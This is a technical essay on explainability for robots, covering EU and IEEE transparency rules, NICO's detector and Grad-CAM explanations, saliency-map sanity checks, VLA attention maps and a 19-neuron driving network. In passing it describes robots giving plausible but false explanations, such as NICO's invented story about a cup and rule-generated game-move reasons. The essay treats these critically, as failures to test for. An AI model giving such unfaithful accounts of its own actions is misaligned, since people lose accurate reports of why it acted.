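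In principle, a complete processing log contains the information for many of these answers, but it is far too long for a listener. At two activations a second, reading those behind one of NICO's grasps would take 39 hours. Even a log in plain words grows quickly. A detector that labels ten objects ten times a second adds 6,000 entries a minute, nearly all of them irrelevant to the lemon.

*Progressive Disclosure* (2018) offers a way to avoid this, drawing on user studies of the E-meter, an intelligent system that was not a robot. Some users wanted only a rough idea of how the system worked, while others wanted detail. The first press of a button therefore shows a brief explanation in plain language, and more detail appears only if the user asks. The same approach could end with an interactive what-if tool for the few people who keep asking.

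### The EU Machinery Regulation

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, sets safety requirements for machines sold in the EU. Its Annex III lists ergonomic principles that manufacturers must take into account to reduce strain on operators. One principle covers machines with "self-evolving" behaviour that work with varying levels of autonomy. Where relevant, such a machine should communicate its planned actions to operators comprehensibly, "such as what it is going to do and why".

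This passage covers only planned actions, so it gives nobody a right to ask why the robot has just knocked over a glass. "Operators" include people who install, clean or repair the machine, but not everyone who stands near it. The regulation's definitions don't include "self-evolving", so it is uncertain whether the term covers a network whose parameters stay fixed after training. The regulation also makes a general allowance for the state of the art, so if a manufacturer can't fully meet a requirement with existing technology, the machine must come as close as possible.

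For the same class of machines, Annex III also requires software that performs a safety function to allow the recording of data on its safety-related decisions. The data must be kept for one year. A safety function protects people from a risk. Software that stops an arm when a hand comes near would normally qualify, but a detector that only tells two kinds of fruit apart would not. The data serve only to show a national authority, on a reasoned request, that the machine complies with the annex. This passage gives an injured operator no right to see them.

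A full activation log would not meet the requirement on planned actions, because under Annex III the information needed to control a machine must also be unambiguous, easy to understand and not so extensive that it overloads the operator.

Many robots in this field fall outside the regulation. It excludes most motor vehicles, so it doesn't cover self-driving cars. It also excludes machines specially designed for temporary research use in laboratories, which probably exempts NICO. Many electrical household appliances are excluded too, and a home robot might count as one, depending on its design and on which other EU rules apply. The regulation fits robots in factories and warehouses best.

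The regulation applies from 20 January 2027. The European Union amended it in July 2026 through the Digital Omnibus on AI, but left the passages on planned actions and safety records unchanged. A Northern Ireland Assembly paper on the amendment still gives January 2027 as the date for the regulation as a whole. The amendment requires the European Commission to add requirements for high-risk AI to Annex III, which must apply by 2 August 2028. These must reflect the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, whose requirements address a lack of transparency among other risks. The duty to explain could therefore become more specific.

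### The IEEE 7001 standard

IEEE, an international association of engineers, publishes technical standards that companies can choose to follow. IEEE 7001-2021 concerns the transparency of autonomous systems, and IEEE includes systems that use machine learning in its scope. It sets levels of transparency for five groups of people, without telling designers how to reach them. Winfield, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *IEEE P7001*, describe the draft of the standard and give these shortened versions of the levels for robots:

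| Level | Users | Accident investigators |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | Nothing |
| 1 | A manual describing how the robot will behave in different circumstances | A recording of the surroundings before and during an accident |
| 2 | The manual as an interactive visualisation or simulation | A time-stamped log of sensor inputs, user commands and motor outputs |
| 3 | A "why did you just do that?" function | A log in a standard format that also contains high-level decisions |
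| 4 | A "what would you do if…?" function | The reasons for those decisions as well |
| 5 | Not defined | Tools for visualising the log |

The published standard also has five levels for each group, according to the IEEE Standards Association's *How To Make Autonomous Systems More Transparent and Trustworthy*. In the draft, each level for investigators includes the ones below it, but the levels for users don't build on one another, so a robot could have a "why" function without an interactive manual.

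A system complies with the draft if it reaches level 1 for just one group, so a user manual can be enough. Winfield and colleagues say that merely claiming compliance would be misleading, and that designers should state the level for every group and choose each level according to the risk. In one of their examples, a company plans a robot vacuum cleaner for hospitals. The company leaves out the "why" function because the robot has only a few behaviours and signals them with lights and sounds. For investigators, it plans to log high-level decisions but not the reasons for them.

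That choice makes sense for a simple cleaning robot, but level 4 is a problem for an end-to-end network, which may have no separate high-level decision and no stored reason to record. The sensor log at level 2 could be more useful to an investigator, if it is exact enough for engineers to recompute the lost activations.

### What the two texts leave open

The Machinery Regulation's passage on planned actions requires only that a reason be comprehensible, not that it be faithful. NICO's false story about a cup hiding the lemon meets that requirement because it is easy to understand. A false reason that put someone in danger might breach other safety requirements, but no one has to test the reason beforehand.

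The IEEE draft goes further by defining transparency as the transfer of honest information relevant to the causes of an action. Winfield and colleagues explain that false or deceptive information cannot comply. However, an assessor only has to determine whether the function for a given level is present, and the levels for users include no experiment to test whether the stated cause was the real one. A manufacturer could sincerely believe NICO's explanation about the cup and pass it on to customers without testing it.

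The group that drafted the standard knew that explanations carry this risk. Its members debated whether a plain log was enough or whether people needed the information put into context, which would involve interpretation and could introduce errors. They also asked whether a deep network is transparent if people can inspect all of it but not understand what it does.

Neither the Machinery Regulation's passage nor the IEEE levels for users require a robot to name the alternative it rejected or to state how sure it was. *A Scoresheet for Explainable AI* (2025), a checklist for assessing AI systems, includes contrastive questions and statements of confidence. It doesn't require a recorder for investigators, because explanations don't need one. This seems wrong for a robot, since the scene on the table changes as soon as the arm moves, and without a recording nobody can check an explanation of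 what the robot did a minute ago.

### Six parts of a sufficient report

A report on one action should start with how the module interpreted its input. The robot acts on that interpretation, and a person watching often can't tell when it is wrong. The report should then name the part of the input that mattered, so the person knows where to look.

To answer a contrastive question, the explanation also has to name the alternative that the module rejected. It should also give a change that would have altered the action, which answers a what-if question and gives the person something to try. Any such change will do if a computer has tested it; it need not be the smallest, which can be hard to find.

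People also need to know the module's confidence in its choice, because they should treat a narrow choice differently from a clear one. Finally, the report should name the component that decided. In a robot with several modules, this is the one where correcting only its output would have changed the action. Engineers need this to repair the robot, and the robot needs it to send a question to the right module. When two components fail together and correcting either one alone changes nothing, the report has to name both.

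The table fills in the six parts for the lemon request, using an invented exchange with NICO. The detector is the imaginary one with three contributions, and the lemon looks round because one end points at the camera.

| Part of the report | Illustration: the person asks for the lemon |
|---|---|
| What the module took the input to be | The yellow object on the left is a peach |
| Which part of the input mattered | Its round outline |
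| Which alternative was rejected | The label "lemon" for the same object |
| What change would have altered the action | Turning the lemon sideways, so that its pointed ends show; NICO would then have reached for it |
| How sure the module was | 73% for "peach", 27% for "lemon" |
| Which component decided | The object detector; the speech module had correctly passed on "lemon" |

The percentages come from the scores of 3.8 and 2.8. A common formula for turning two scores into probabilities gives the peach 1 / (1 + e⁻¹) = 0.73. Such a figure is useful only if the detector is right about 73% of the time when it outputs 73%, which engineers have to check on pictures with known labels.

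The person at the table doesn't need all six parts. NICO could say, "I took the yellow thing on the left for a peach because it looks round from here. Could you turn it sideways?" The robot can leave out the percentages and the name of the component until someone asks, but it should save them for the engineer.

The table is harder to fill in for an end-to-end network. NICO's grasping network returns six joint positions, so it has no label to report and no second-ranked label to compare it with. The rejected alternative could be any other arm position, and the person asking may have to specify one, such as the hand two centimetres higher. An end-to-end network also has no separate modules to choose between when tracing an error, although in some VLAs an engineer can try to tell whether the error began in the image-and-language network or in the action expert.

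Any of the six parts could be plausible but false. The fourth is the easiest to check, because a person can turn the lemon and ask again, which takes seconds and doesn't require inspecting the network. If NICO still can't find the lemon, the report was wrong about what would help.

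## The humanoid NICO explains what it sees and how it grasps

NICO responds to the lemon request by showing surprise on its face, then saying that it can't identify a lemon. When the person asks for more detail, a screen shows which objects it has detected. *What's on Your Mind, NICO?* (Kerzel, Ambsdorf and colleagues, 2022) uses this scene to illustrate a framework with three levels of explanation.

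The framework starts from the observation that people attribute thoughts and intentions to a robot much as they do to another person, and can be wrong about them. An explanation should give the person a correct idea of the robot's current state and keep that idea accurate. Explanations also take time and interrupt the task, so the robot should start with the least intrusive kind and use more intrusive ones only when that isn't enough.

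The least intrusive signals are looks, gestures and facial expressions. In a test with 20 people, participants reliably recognised five of the seven expressions that NICO's LEDs can show, including surprise. A person who sees a surprised face knows at once that something is wrong, but not what. The next level is words, which suit NICO's control program because its facts and steps are already readable. The last level combines pictures with words and is mainly for neural modules. Weber and Wermter had already pointed out that a humanoid robot can hardly convey the importance of image regions through speech and gestures. NICO has no screen of its own, so the person has to turn away from the table to look at one.

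The framework uses pictures because most methods for explaining neural networks in 2022 produced them. Kerzel and colleagues wanted later research to put a network's reasons into words faithfully. In the meantime, they tested what was already possible on two of NICO's modules, an object detector and the grasping network.

### Putting the detector's output into words

The detector is RetinaNet, a network that returns a box, a label and a confidence between 0 and 1 for each object it finds. Kerzel and colleagues trained it on 350 computer-generated pictures of 18 everyday objects. On 35 new generated pictures, it found nearly all 105 objects but reported a few twice. It did much worse on 20 real photographs containing 119 objects, where it missed many, mislabelled others and often reported the same object more than once.

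A common remedy is to ignore detections below a minimum confidence. Precision is the share of detections that are correct, and recall is the share of objects that the detector finds. The last two columns are calculated from the percentages.

| Minimum confidence | Precision | Recall | Correct detections | Wrong detections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 77% | 63% | about 75 | about 22 |
| 0.7 | 92% | 59% | about 70 | about 6 |

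(A table in the same paper gives slightly lower precision, 74% and 88%.)

When NICO detects an object with a confidence of 0.7 or above, it draws a green box around it and reports it without hedging. Between 0.5 and 0.7, it draws a red box and hedges, as in "Perhaps I found a red mug with low confidence of 0.56."

Even "perhaps" overstates NICO's reliability. Raising the confidence limit from 0.5 to 0.7 removes about 21 detections, only about five of them correct. So when NICO said "perhaps" about an object in these photographs, it would have been right about one time in four, although its stated confidence was always above one half. The sample is small, but it shows that an unchecked confidence figure can be very misleading.

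A second rule removes duplicate detections. It divides the area that two boxes share by the total area they cover, a ratio known as intersection over union. If the ratio is above 0.85, the rule treats the boxes as the same object and keeps only the detection with the higher confidence. For example, two boxes of 100 by 100 pixels, one shifted five pixels to the right of the other, share 95 × 100 = 9,500 pixels and cover 105 × 100 = 10,500. Their ratio is 0.90, so the rule keeps only one. With a shift of ten pixels, the ratio would be 0.82 and the rule would keep both.

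This rule produces the most useful sentence for the person who wants the lemon. NICO can report that it found a lemon with a score of 0.77, but in the same place as a peach with a score of 0.93. This tells the person which label the rule rejected, and it tells NICO's control program that the "peach" might be worth checking again. The scores can be very close. In one photograph, the rule chose a bowl at 0.69 over a mug at 0.68.

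The rule also lowers recall, from 63% to 56% at the lower limit and from 59% to 53% at the higher one, because the label it discards is often correct.

All of these sentences come from the detector's output and two hand-written rules. If an engineer replaced RetinaNet with a different network that returned the same boxes, labels and confidences, NICO would say the same things. Its sentence about the lemon and the peach accurately describes how the overlap rule discarded the lemon, but it doesn't explain why the network assigned 0.93 to "peach". Kerzel and colleagues acknowledge that the method provides no insight into RetinaNet itself. NICO can't tell the person which part of the picture mattered or whether turning the lemon would help, and it can explain little about the 37% of objects that never reached a confidence of 0.5 under the right label.

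### Grad-CAM on the grasping network

The grasping network outputs only six joint positions, with no labels or confidences to put into words. Kerzel and colleagues therefore used Grad-CAM, a method for making saliency maps that Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues developed mainly for image classifiers (*Grad-CAM*, 2016). Unlike an earlier method, Grad-CAM works on a finished network, so engineers don't have to rebuild and retrain it.

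Grad-CAM uses the last convolutional layer, because its activations still have a position in the picture. In NICO's network this layer produces 32 grids of activations, one per filter, which are known as feature maps. With Aₖ for feature map k, y for the output to explain and Z for the number of positions in a map, the calculation is

αₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ ∂y/∂Aₖ[i, j]

L[i, j] = max(0, Σₖ αₖ Aₖ[i, j])

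Here ∂y/∂Aₖ[i, j] is the gradient of the output with respect to one activation. The first line averages these gradients over each map to get that map's weight. The second line multiplies each map by its weight, adds the maps together at each position, and replaces negative totals with zero. A program then enlarges the result to the size of the picture and overlays it as a heatmap.

Suppose there are only two feature maps, each with four positions. Map 1 responds to the object NICO should grasp and map 2 to a ball lying on the table:

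```
map 1        map 2
5 1          0 1
0 0          0 4
```

Let y be the value of a shoulder joint, and let the weights be 0.2 for map 1 and −0.1 for map 2. The top left is (0.2 × 5) − (0.1 × 0) = 1.0, and the top right is (0.2 × 1) − (0.1 × 1) = 0.1. The bottom left is 0. The bottom right is (0.2 × 0) − (0.1 × 4) = −0.4, which the last step sets to 0. The heatmap is therefore bright over the object and dark over the ball, even though the ball lowers the joint value.

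Grad-CAM keeps only the regions that push the output up. This makes sense for a classifier that detects dogs, where regions that lower the "dog" score probably belong to something else, such as a cat. But lowering a joint value moves the arm just as much as raising it. Selvaraju and colleagues also describe a version that reverses the sign of the gradients. In the example, it would give 0.4 at the bottom right and zero everywhere else. To see everything that influences a joint, an engineer needs both versions, which means twelve heatmaps for NICO's six joints.

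Averaging the gradients also causes a problem when a network's output depends on where things are. If a feature map responds to anything red, it might have an activation of 5 at a red patch on the left and the same at another on the right. Raising the left activation moves the joint (gradient 0.8), while raising the right one does nothing (gradient 0). If these are the only two positions, the average gradient is 0.4 and both patches get a heat of 2.0. The right patch then looks as important as the left, even though small changes there have no effect. If the gradients were 0.3 and −0.3, they would cancel out and both patches would be dark.

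Grad-CAM also explains only one number at a time. Kerzel and colleagues picked the first shoulder joint, so their heatmaps don't explain the elbow or wrist movements. *DynaFLIP* (2026), a paper on networks that process images for robots, instead uses the error of the whole predicted action as the target, so the heatmap marks the regions that support an accurate prediction. Calculating this error, however, requires knowing the correct action, which is possible with recorded examples but not while the robot is working.

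### The red ball

To see how clutter affects grasping, Kerzel and colleagues generated four datasets of 400 samples. Each sample pairs a picture of a red and blue object on a table with joint positions that would grasp it. One dataset shows only this object, and the other three add a small green, grey or red ball. They trained the network five times on each dataset. The error below is the average squared difference between the network's joint values and the correct ones, with each joint's range scaled to run from 0 to 1.

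| Ball in the pictures | Mean squared error | Standard deviation over five runs | Typical error as a share of the joint's range |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0376 | 0.0083 | 19% |
| Green | 0.0731 | 0.00004 | 27% |
| Grey | 0.0845 | 0.0003 | 29% |
| Red | 0.0977 | 0.0064 | 31% |

Kerzel and colleagues conclude that a ball does more harm the more it resembles the object. They expect that the network could learn to ignore the ball with more than 400 samples.

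Another possible explanation is that the three networks trained with a ball ignored the picture and always returned nearly the same joint values. If the correct values were spread evenly over their range, a network that always returned 0.5 would have an error of 1/12, or 0.083, and all three networks are close to this. With the green ball, the five training runs also ended with almost exactly the same error, as they would if each had settled on a nearly constant output. If so, the ball kept the networks from learning the task at all, and the differences between the colours may come from the datasets. An engineer could check this by moving the object and seeing whether the arm's target changes.

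The training runs required a series of datasets, so they can't explain a grasp while a person is waiting. Grad-CAM can, because it needs only one picture and a trained network. Kerzel and colleagues applied it to the best network trained on the dataset without a ball. In the heatmaps, the red and blue halves of the object were both bright, and so was a red ball when the picture contained one. The researchers conclude that the network has not learned to ignore clutter and that this explains possible grasping errors.

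That is a reasonable suspicion, but the heatmap alone doesn't establish it. No training picture contained a ball, so the network had no chance to learn to ignore one. The heatmap also can't explain the errors in the table's last three rows, because other networks made them. The ball might also be bright only because it is red. Each activation in the last convolutional layer depends on a patch of only five by five pixels, and in a patch that small the ball looks much like the red half of the object. Both will therefore activate the same filters. Since Grad-CAM gives each filter one weight for the whole picture, both will light up, whether or not the later layers use what is at the ball's position.

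Still, the heatmap helps the engineer choose which experiment to try, which a printout of the whole computation does not. The engineer can edit the ball out of the picture and compare the six joint values before and after. If the shoulder moves by ten degrees, the ball matters, but if nothing changes, the heatmap was misleading.

A person without training may not know how to interpret the heatmap's coloured patches. Kerzel and colleagues suggest that NICO show the heatmap with an instruction to look for bright areas outside the object, but the person still has to work out what those areas mean. For NICO to say "the red ball is distracting me", another module would have to recognise the bright area as a ball, and someone would have to check that the sentence is true.

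### Testing whether a saliency map depends on the network

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) compared saliency heatmaps with the output of an edge detector, which traces outlines without using a trained network. Some widely used saliency methods produced strikingly similar pictures, so a heatmap is not reliable just because it highlights sensible objects.

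They proposed two tests. In the first, they replaced a trained network's parameters with random numbers, layer by layer from the output backwards, and made a new map after each step. Since this destroys what the network has learned, a map that depends on the learning must change. In the second, they shuffled the labels of the training pictures and trained a new network until it had memorised more than 95% of the shuffled labels. This network has learned no real connection between pictures and labels, so its maps should differ from those of a network trained on the correct labels.

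Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed both tests. Guided Backpropagation, which follows gradients backwards through the network but drops the negative ones, failed, and so did its combination with Grad-CAM. The maps from these two methods hardly changed even when every layer was random. Some other methods gave mixed results. In their maps of a bird photograph, the bird's outline was still visible after many layers had become random, but the signs of the values were no longer related to the original map. An engineer judging by eye could have mistaken a randomized network's map for a good explanation.

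*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) shows that the first test is limited because its outcome depends on the pictures used. When a picture contains two objects and only one determines the label, there is a right answer for the map to match, and both plain gradients and Guided Backpropagation pass. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) applies both tests to detectors, a type of network that includes RetinaNet.

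Grad-CAM's success with classifiers may not carry over to a network that outputs joint positions. The engineer would have to repeat the test on NICO by randomising the grasping network's weights and checking whether the red ball stays bright in the heatmap.

Passing shows only that a map depends on the network, not that it marks the right regions. Selvaraju and colleagues tested whether it does by covering patches of 2,510 photographs one at a time and measuring how much the classifier's score changed. They then ranked the patches by that change and compared the ranking with Grad-CAM's. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none, Grad-CAM scored 0.254, which is better than Guided Backpropagation's 0.168 but still a weak match.

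Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, tested something closer to a robot, networks that had learned to play video games by trial and error. They examined the explanations that people base on saliency maps. In the game Breakout, a player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks and scores well by breaking through to the top. The maps are often bright around a gap in the wall, and a popular explanation is that the network has learned to aim for gaps. Atrey and colleagues moved the whole pattern of bricks sideways. If the explanation were right, the bright spot should have moved with the gap and stayed just as strong, but its strength depended on where the gap was.

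In Amidar, a game resembling Pac-Man, the maps were bright over the displayed score, as if the network used the score to navigate. Atrey and colleagues altered the number on the screen in four ways. The network's play worsened by different amounts, but the brightness changed over time in nearly the same way in each case, so the maps couldn't be used to tell harmless changes from damaging ones. They could reject a third explanation, that enemies become brighter on the maps as they get closer, without altering the game, because the recorded distances and brightness values were almost unrelated.

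Atrey and colleagues also reviewed 90 papers and found 46 claims that used saliency maps as evidence about a network's behaviour. Researchers had run a further experiment for only three of those claims. Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are good for exploring and forming hypotheses, but can't serve as explanations on their own.

The original Grad-CAM paper contains a good example of exploring. Selvaraju and colleagues trained a classifier to tell doctors from nurses, and it got 82% right on a balanced set of photographs. The heatmaps were bright over faces and hair, which suggested that the classifier was relying on gender. They checked the training pictures and found that 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. After they added female doctors and male nurses, a retrained network got 90% right, which supported their suspicion.

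### Saliency maps for robots in 2025 and 2026

Clutter is still a problem for much larger models. *Contact-Anchored Policies* (2026) reports that the VLA π0.5 picked up the wrong object more often as the number of objects in the scene grew. *Distracted Robot* (2025) cites a small study in which replacing the surrounding objects lowered a robot's success rate by up to 50%. A reliable explanation of what influences a robot's movements would therefore be as useful now as it was for NICO.

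Many researchers still use saliency maps as illustrations. *Rethinking Implicit Spatial Representation in Visuomotor Policy Learning* (2026), for example, compares ways of summarising image features for a robot and presents maps concentrated on the object and the gripper as agreeing with its measured results. The maps are exploratory, and the paper's argument is based on the measurements.

Researchers don't always get concentrated maps. *Enhancing Visual Domain Robustness in Behaviour Cloning via Saliency-Guided Augmentation* (2026) shows maps for a robot that picks up a nut with a handle and fits it onto a peg. While the robot reaches for the nut, the map from one camera is bright around the nut and the gripper, but the map from the wrist camera is bright only on the handle. When the robot lifts the nut, the brightness moves away from it. The maps made more sense to people when the policy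 used only the current picture than when it also used earlier ones. A strange map might mean that the policy relies on the wrong thing, or that it no longer needs to see the nut once the gripper has closed on it, and researchers can't tell which from the map.

The paper also uses the maps to guide changes to the training pictures, so that policies cope better with clutter. For this purpose, a map only has to improve training, which researchers can measure, even if the map makes sense to no one.

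VLAs allow a new kind of heatmap because they are transformers, which pass information between parts of the input by attention. For each image patch and each word, the network calculates how much to draw from every other patch and word. Averaging the amounts that the action draws from each image patch gives a heatmap with almost no extra computation. In *VLA-Trace*, Shi, Ren and colleagues (2026) made such heatmaps for π0.5 and OpenVLA, and also blocked the connections to test whether they matter. The table shows the share of successful attempts in two sets of simulated tasks from LIBERO, a standard test, with 200 attempts per figure. The blocking applies only while the model generates the action.

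| Model and task set | Nothing blocked | Action cut off from the words | Action cut off from the image |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, LIBERO-10 | 93.5% | 39.0% | 0% |
| π0.5, LIBERO-Spatial | 98.5% | 99.0% | 0% |
| OpenVLA, LIBERO-10 | 58.0% | 0% | 1.0% |
| OpenVLA, LIBERO-Spatial | 75.5% | 0% | 44.0% |

The direct connection from image to action is indispensable for π0.5, so a heatmap of it at least describes something the robot needs. OpenVLA, however, still succeeded in 44% of attempts on LIBERO-Spatial with this connection blocked. The visual information must have reached the action through the words, whose activations already contained some of it, and a heatmap of the direct connection does not show this route.

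Shi, Ren and colleagues also found that both models' attention tends to fall on the regions that matter for handling the objects, but the robots often ignore small changes in the instruction. A heatmap that is bright over the right object therefore doesn't prove that the robot chose that object because of the instruction.

Another approach creates the map by intervening on the image. *Embodied Interpretability* (2026) blurs random parts of the camera image, runs the VLA on each altered version and scores each region by its effect on the action. The maps can reveal when the action depends on things like wall colour, reflections or irrelevant objects. The method is slow, because 100 altered versions take 100 runs of a model with billions of parameters for every moment explained. That is acceptable for an engineer but hardly for a person at the table. Blurring also creates pictures that never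 occur in reality, and a network may react to them in ways that reveal little about its normal behaviour, as Atrey and colleagues had pointed out for game-playing networks.

The results of faithfulness tests depend on how researchers set them up. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), which studies saliency maps for breast scans, lists the size of the altered regions and what replaces them among the choices that affect the result. Methods in the style of Grad-CAM can also use different formulas. An audit, *Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers* (2026), describes several that multiply gradients and attention values directly, without averaging the gradients into one weight per map. Adebayo and colleagues tested the original formula, so their result doesn't cover these variants.

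Researchers have also begun to measure saliency. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tracks how saliency maps change during training. It cites an earlier study of game-playing networks whose maps gradually came to resemble where human players look, and whose scores rose with the resemblance. Such measurement is more systematic than picking out a few striking images, but a correlation still can't explain why a robot made a particular movement.

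### Two robots play a board game

*Explain yourself! Effects of Explanations in Human-Robot Interaction* (Ambsdorf, Munir and colleagues, 2022) shows how people respond to explanations that are plausible but not faithful. In the experiment, two simulated NICOs played Ultimate Tic-Tac-Toe, a game on nine small boards that together form a large one. Both robots used the same neural network, trained on 80,000 practice games. One robot gave a reason for each move, and the other only announced its moves.

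A separate program, not the network, produced the robot's reasons by applying 12 hand-written rules to the board and the chosen move. For instance, if the move stopped the opponent from completing a row, the robot said that it had blocked the opponent. This statement could be true of the board and still have nothing to do with how the network chose the move, because the program would have given the same reason for the same move picked at random.

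The experiment ran online with 92 participants. Each watched three short clips in which each robot made three moves, and bet on the winner after every clip. In one group the red robot gave reasons, in another the blue robot did, and in a control group neither did. Afterwards the participants rated both robots on standard questionnaires.

Participants found the robots that gave reasons more lively and more human-like, with an average human-likeness score of 12.4 points against 11.0 for their opponents. But they did not find them more intelligent, likeable, safe or competent, and they did not bet on them more often. In the two groups where one robot gave reasons, that robot received 90 of the 183 bets. In the control group, 57 of 93 bets went to the red robot although the two behaved alike, so the colour, the voice or the particular moves may have influenced people more than the reasons did.

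Ambsdorf and colleagues note that the robot that gave reasons also talked more, which may be enough to explain why it seemed livelier. A third robot that talked just as much without giving reasons, for example by describing the board, would have shown whether the reasons themselves made a difference.

Kerzel and colleagues later acknowledged that these explanations were not faithful to the network, but they still took the result as evidence that explanations matter in social interaction. The result is evidence that talking changes how a robot comes across, but it doesn't support explaining neural modules truthfully, because the robot's ratings for human-likeness rose even though it had no truthful explanation to give. A company that tested its robots only with questionnaires of this kind would have no reason to prefer a faithful explanation to a cheaper invented one.

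Another experiment with NICO took a more useful measurement by recording participants' behaviour as well as giving them questionnaires. Participants helped the robot practise grasping, and in one version NICO told them what it was doing, when it had failed and what it needed. These messages came from its control program and reflected the program's actual state. Participants who received them stepped in more often on their own initiative to make sure NICO could handle the object.

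A study of the detector or the grasping network could compare a tested explanation with a false one that is equally long and fluent. The researchers could measure how many people get NICO to hand over the lemon, how long they take, and whether they can predict what the robot will do when the fruit changes position.

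## A driving network with nineteen control neurons

Saliency maps are an attempt to explain a network after it is built. Another approach is to make the decision-making part small enough for a person to read. Lechner, Hasani and colleagues (2020) tried this in *Neural Circuit Policies Enabling Auditable Autonomy* with a network that steered a real car and whose control part had 19 neurons.

The design borrows from the worm *C. elegans*. *Comparative Analysis of Liquid Neural Networks and LSTM for Sequential Pattern Recognition* (2026) recounts that biologists have mapped all 302 of the worm's neurons and their roughly 7,000 connections. This small nervous system is enough for the worm to crawl and to navigate by chemicals and temperature. A forerunner of the design, *Can a Compact Neuronal Circuit Policy be Re-purposed* (2018), used a small worm-like circuit to park a rover. One of the circuit's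 neurons became active during right turns and another during left turns.

### Four groups of neurons

*Interpretable Recurrent Neural Networks in Continuous-time Control Environments* (Hasani, 2020) describes the full design. A convolutional network reduces each camera picture to 32 numbers, which the sensory neurons hold. These neurons feed 12 interneurons, which feed six command neurons, which feed one motor neuron. The motor neuron's state sets how sharply the car turns. The count of 19 leaves out the sensory neurons because they only hold inputs.

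The researchers chose the groups, but a program randomly picked the individual connections and whether each would initially raise or lower the receiving neuron's activity. The command neurons also connect to one another. There are 253 connections, or synapses, in total, about half of the 498 that this layout allows.

Each neuron has a state x that changes over time:

x_new = (c·x + g·r + Σⱼ sⱼEⱼ) / (c + g + Σⱼ sⱼ)

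sⱼ = wⱼ σ(γⱼ(xⱼ − μⱼ))

A neuron's new state is a weighted average of its old state x, a resting value r, and a target value Eⱼ for each incoming synapse. The weights c and g stay fixed while the car drives. The weight sⱼ is computed from xⱼ, the state of the sending neuron, using the sigmoid function σ and three trained numbers.

Suppose a neuron starts at 0 with r = 0, c = 8 and g = 1, and has one synapse with a target of 1. The first step moves the neuron to 1/10 = 0.1 if the synapse's weight is 1, and to 3/12 = 0.25 if the weight is 3. The program takes six such steps per camera picture, which bring the neuron to 0.37 with the first weight and 0.68 with the second. The stronger signal raises the end point from 0.5 to 0.75, and the neuron also approaches it faster, covering 91% of the distance in six steps instead of 74%. Because the input changes the neuron's speed, the researchers call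 this a liquid time-constant neuron.

Working through the control part by hand for one picture takes about 4,600 multiplications, plus the sigmoids and divisions. At one per second, the multiplications would take about an hour and a quarter, so the control part comes close to passing Lipton's strict test.

### Training and road tests

The team trained the convolutional network and the control part together on recordings of human driving. The target for each picture was the curvature of the driver's path. The training sequences lasted about half a second, because people don't need to remember the road from long ago to stay in their lane, and a network with a longer memory might learn accidental patterns.

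One comparison used about five hours of driving around Boston, after the researchers removed lane changes, crossings and congestion. Another used 94 minutes from a private test track. The other networks were a large convolutional network without memory and two networks with memory, a continuous-time recurrent network (CT-RNN) and the widely used LSTM. Lower errors are better, and the two error columns are not comparable.

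| Network | Convolutional parameters | Control parameters | Error, Boston | Error, test track |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large convolutional network | 5,068,900 (whole network) | none separate | 4.28 | 6.44 |
| CT-RNN, 64 neurons | 79,420 | 6,273 | 3.43 | 4.62 |
| LSTM, 64 neurons | 79,420 | 24,897 | 3.17 | 3.70 |
| Neural circuit policy, 19 neurons | 79,420 | 1,065 | 3.22 | 5.09 |

The Boston errors varied so much between test sets that the differences mean little. How the 19 neurons are connected may matter, since the error rose to about 5.2 when Hasani connected them at random or connected each one to all the others, but those results varied just as widely.

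The whole network has 80,485 parameters, 63 times fewer than the large convolutional network but only 23% fewer than the LSTM version. A statement from one of the institutes involved, IST Austria's *New Deep Learning Models* (2020), gives 75,000. The difference probably comes from padding. Hasani's list of layers gives exactly 79,420 convolutional parameters with padding and 73,852 without it. Adding the 1,065 control parameters brings these totals to 80,485 and 74,917.

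For the road test, each network steered a Toyota Prius around the track at 16 km/h. Each drove five laps with clean pictures and two at each of three levels of random noise. At the highest noise level, the typical disturbance to a pixel was about half the range from black to white. When the car left the road, a person steered it back and recorded a crash. Hasani reports that the 19-neuron network was much less likely than the others to leave the road as the noise increased. The LSTM had the lowest errors on recordings, but it crashed in two examples where the CT-RNN and the 19-neuron network did not.

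A few laps per network is weak evidence, and the networks were also trained differently. The convolutional part of the 19-neuron network had a learning rate one-twentieth of that used for the others, which could explain some of the network's resistance to noise.

### Reading a neuron during a left turn

Hasani plotted the state of every neuron along the car's route. One interneuron becomes active and reacts faster in left turns. One command neuron is active on straight stretches and switches off in left turns. An engineer who sees the interneuron's activity rise and the command neuron's fall can tell that the control part is handling a left turn. In IST Austria's statement, Hasani says that the role of every cell in any driving decision can be identified.

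The plots support the weaker claim that the neurons' activity matches the road. An engineer could test whether the interneuron causes the turn by replaying a recorded left turn, holding the neuron at its straight-road value and checking whether the steering changes. Hasani describes no such test of the driving network, but the network is small enough to make one easy. Excluding the motor neuron, it has 18 neurons with 262,144 possible subsets, and a computer could switch off each subset in turn for a saved moment. NICO's dense layers have far too many subsets for this.

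Even a successful test would explain only how the control part produced a left turn. A passenger would ask what on the road made the car turn.

### The convolutional network remains closed

The control part receives information about the road only through the 32 numbers from the convolutional network, and training does not label those numbers. One number might respond to the edge of the road, to a shadow that often lies along the edge, or to a mixture of both. If a shadow makes the car swerve, the control neurons would correctly show a turn, but the reason for it would lie among the other 99% of the parameters. Computing the 32 numbers by hand for one picture would take almost a year. Some later designs for large driving networks add a readable layer in which each number must represent something people can name.

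Hasani used a saliency method called VisualBackProp to see what the convolutional layers respond to. It averages the activations in each layer over all filters, then multiplies the averages together from the last layer back towards the picture. The calculation doesn't use the control neurons. If someone replaced all 1,065 control parameters with random numbers, the map for a given picture would stay the same, even though the car would probably leave the road. The map would therefore fail the first step of Adebayo and colleagues' randomisation test, which randomises parameters starting at the output. The map shows where the convolutional layers are active, but the steering may depend on only some of that activity.

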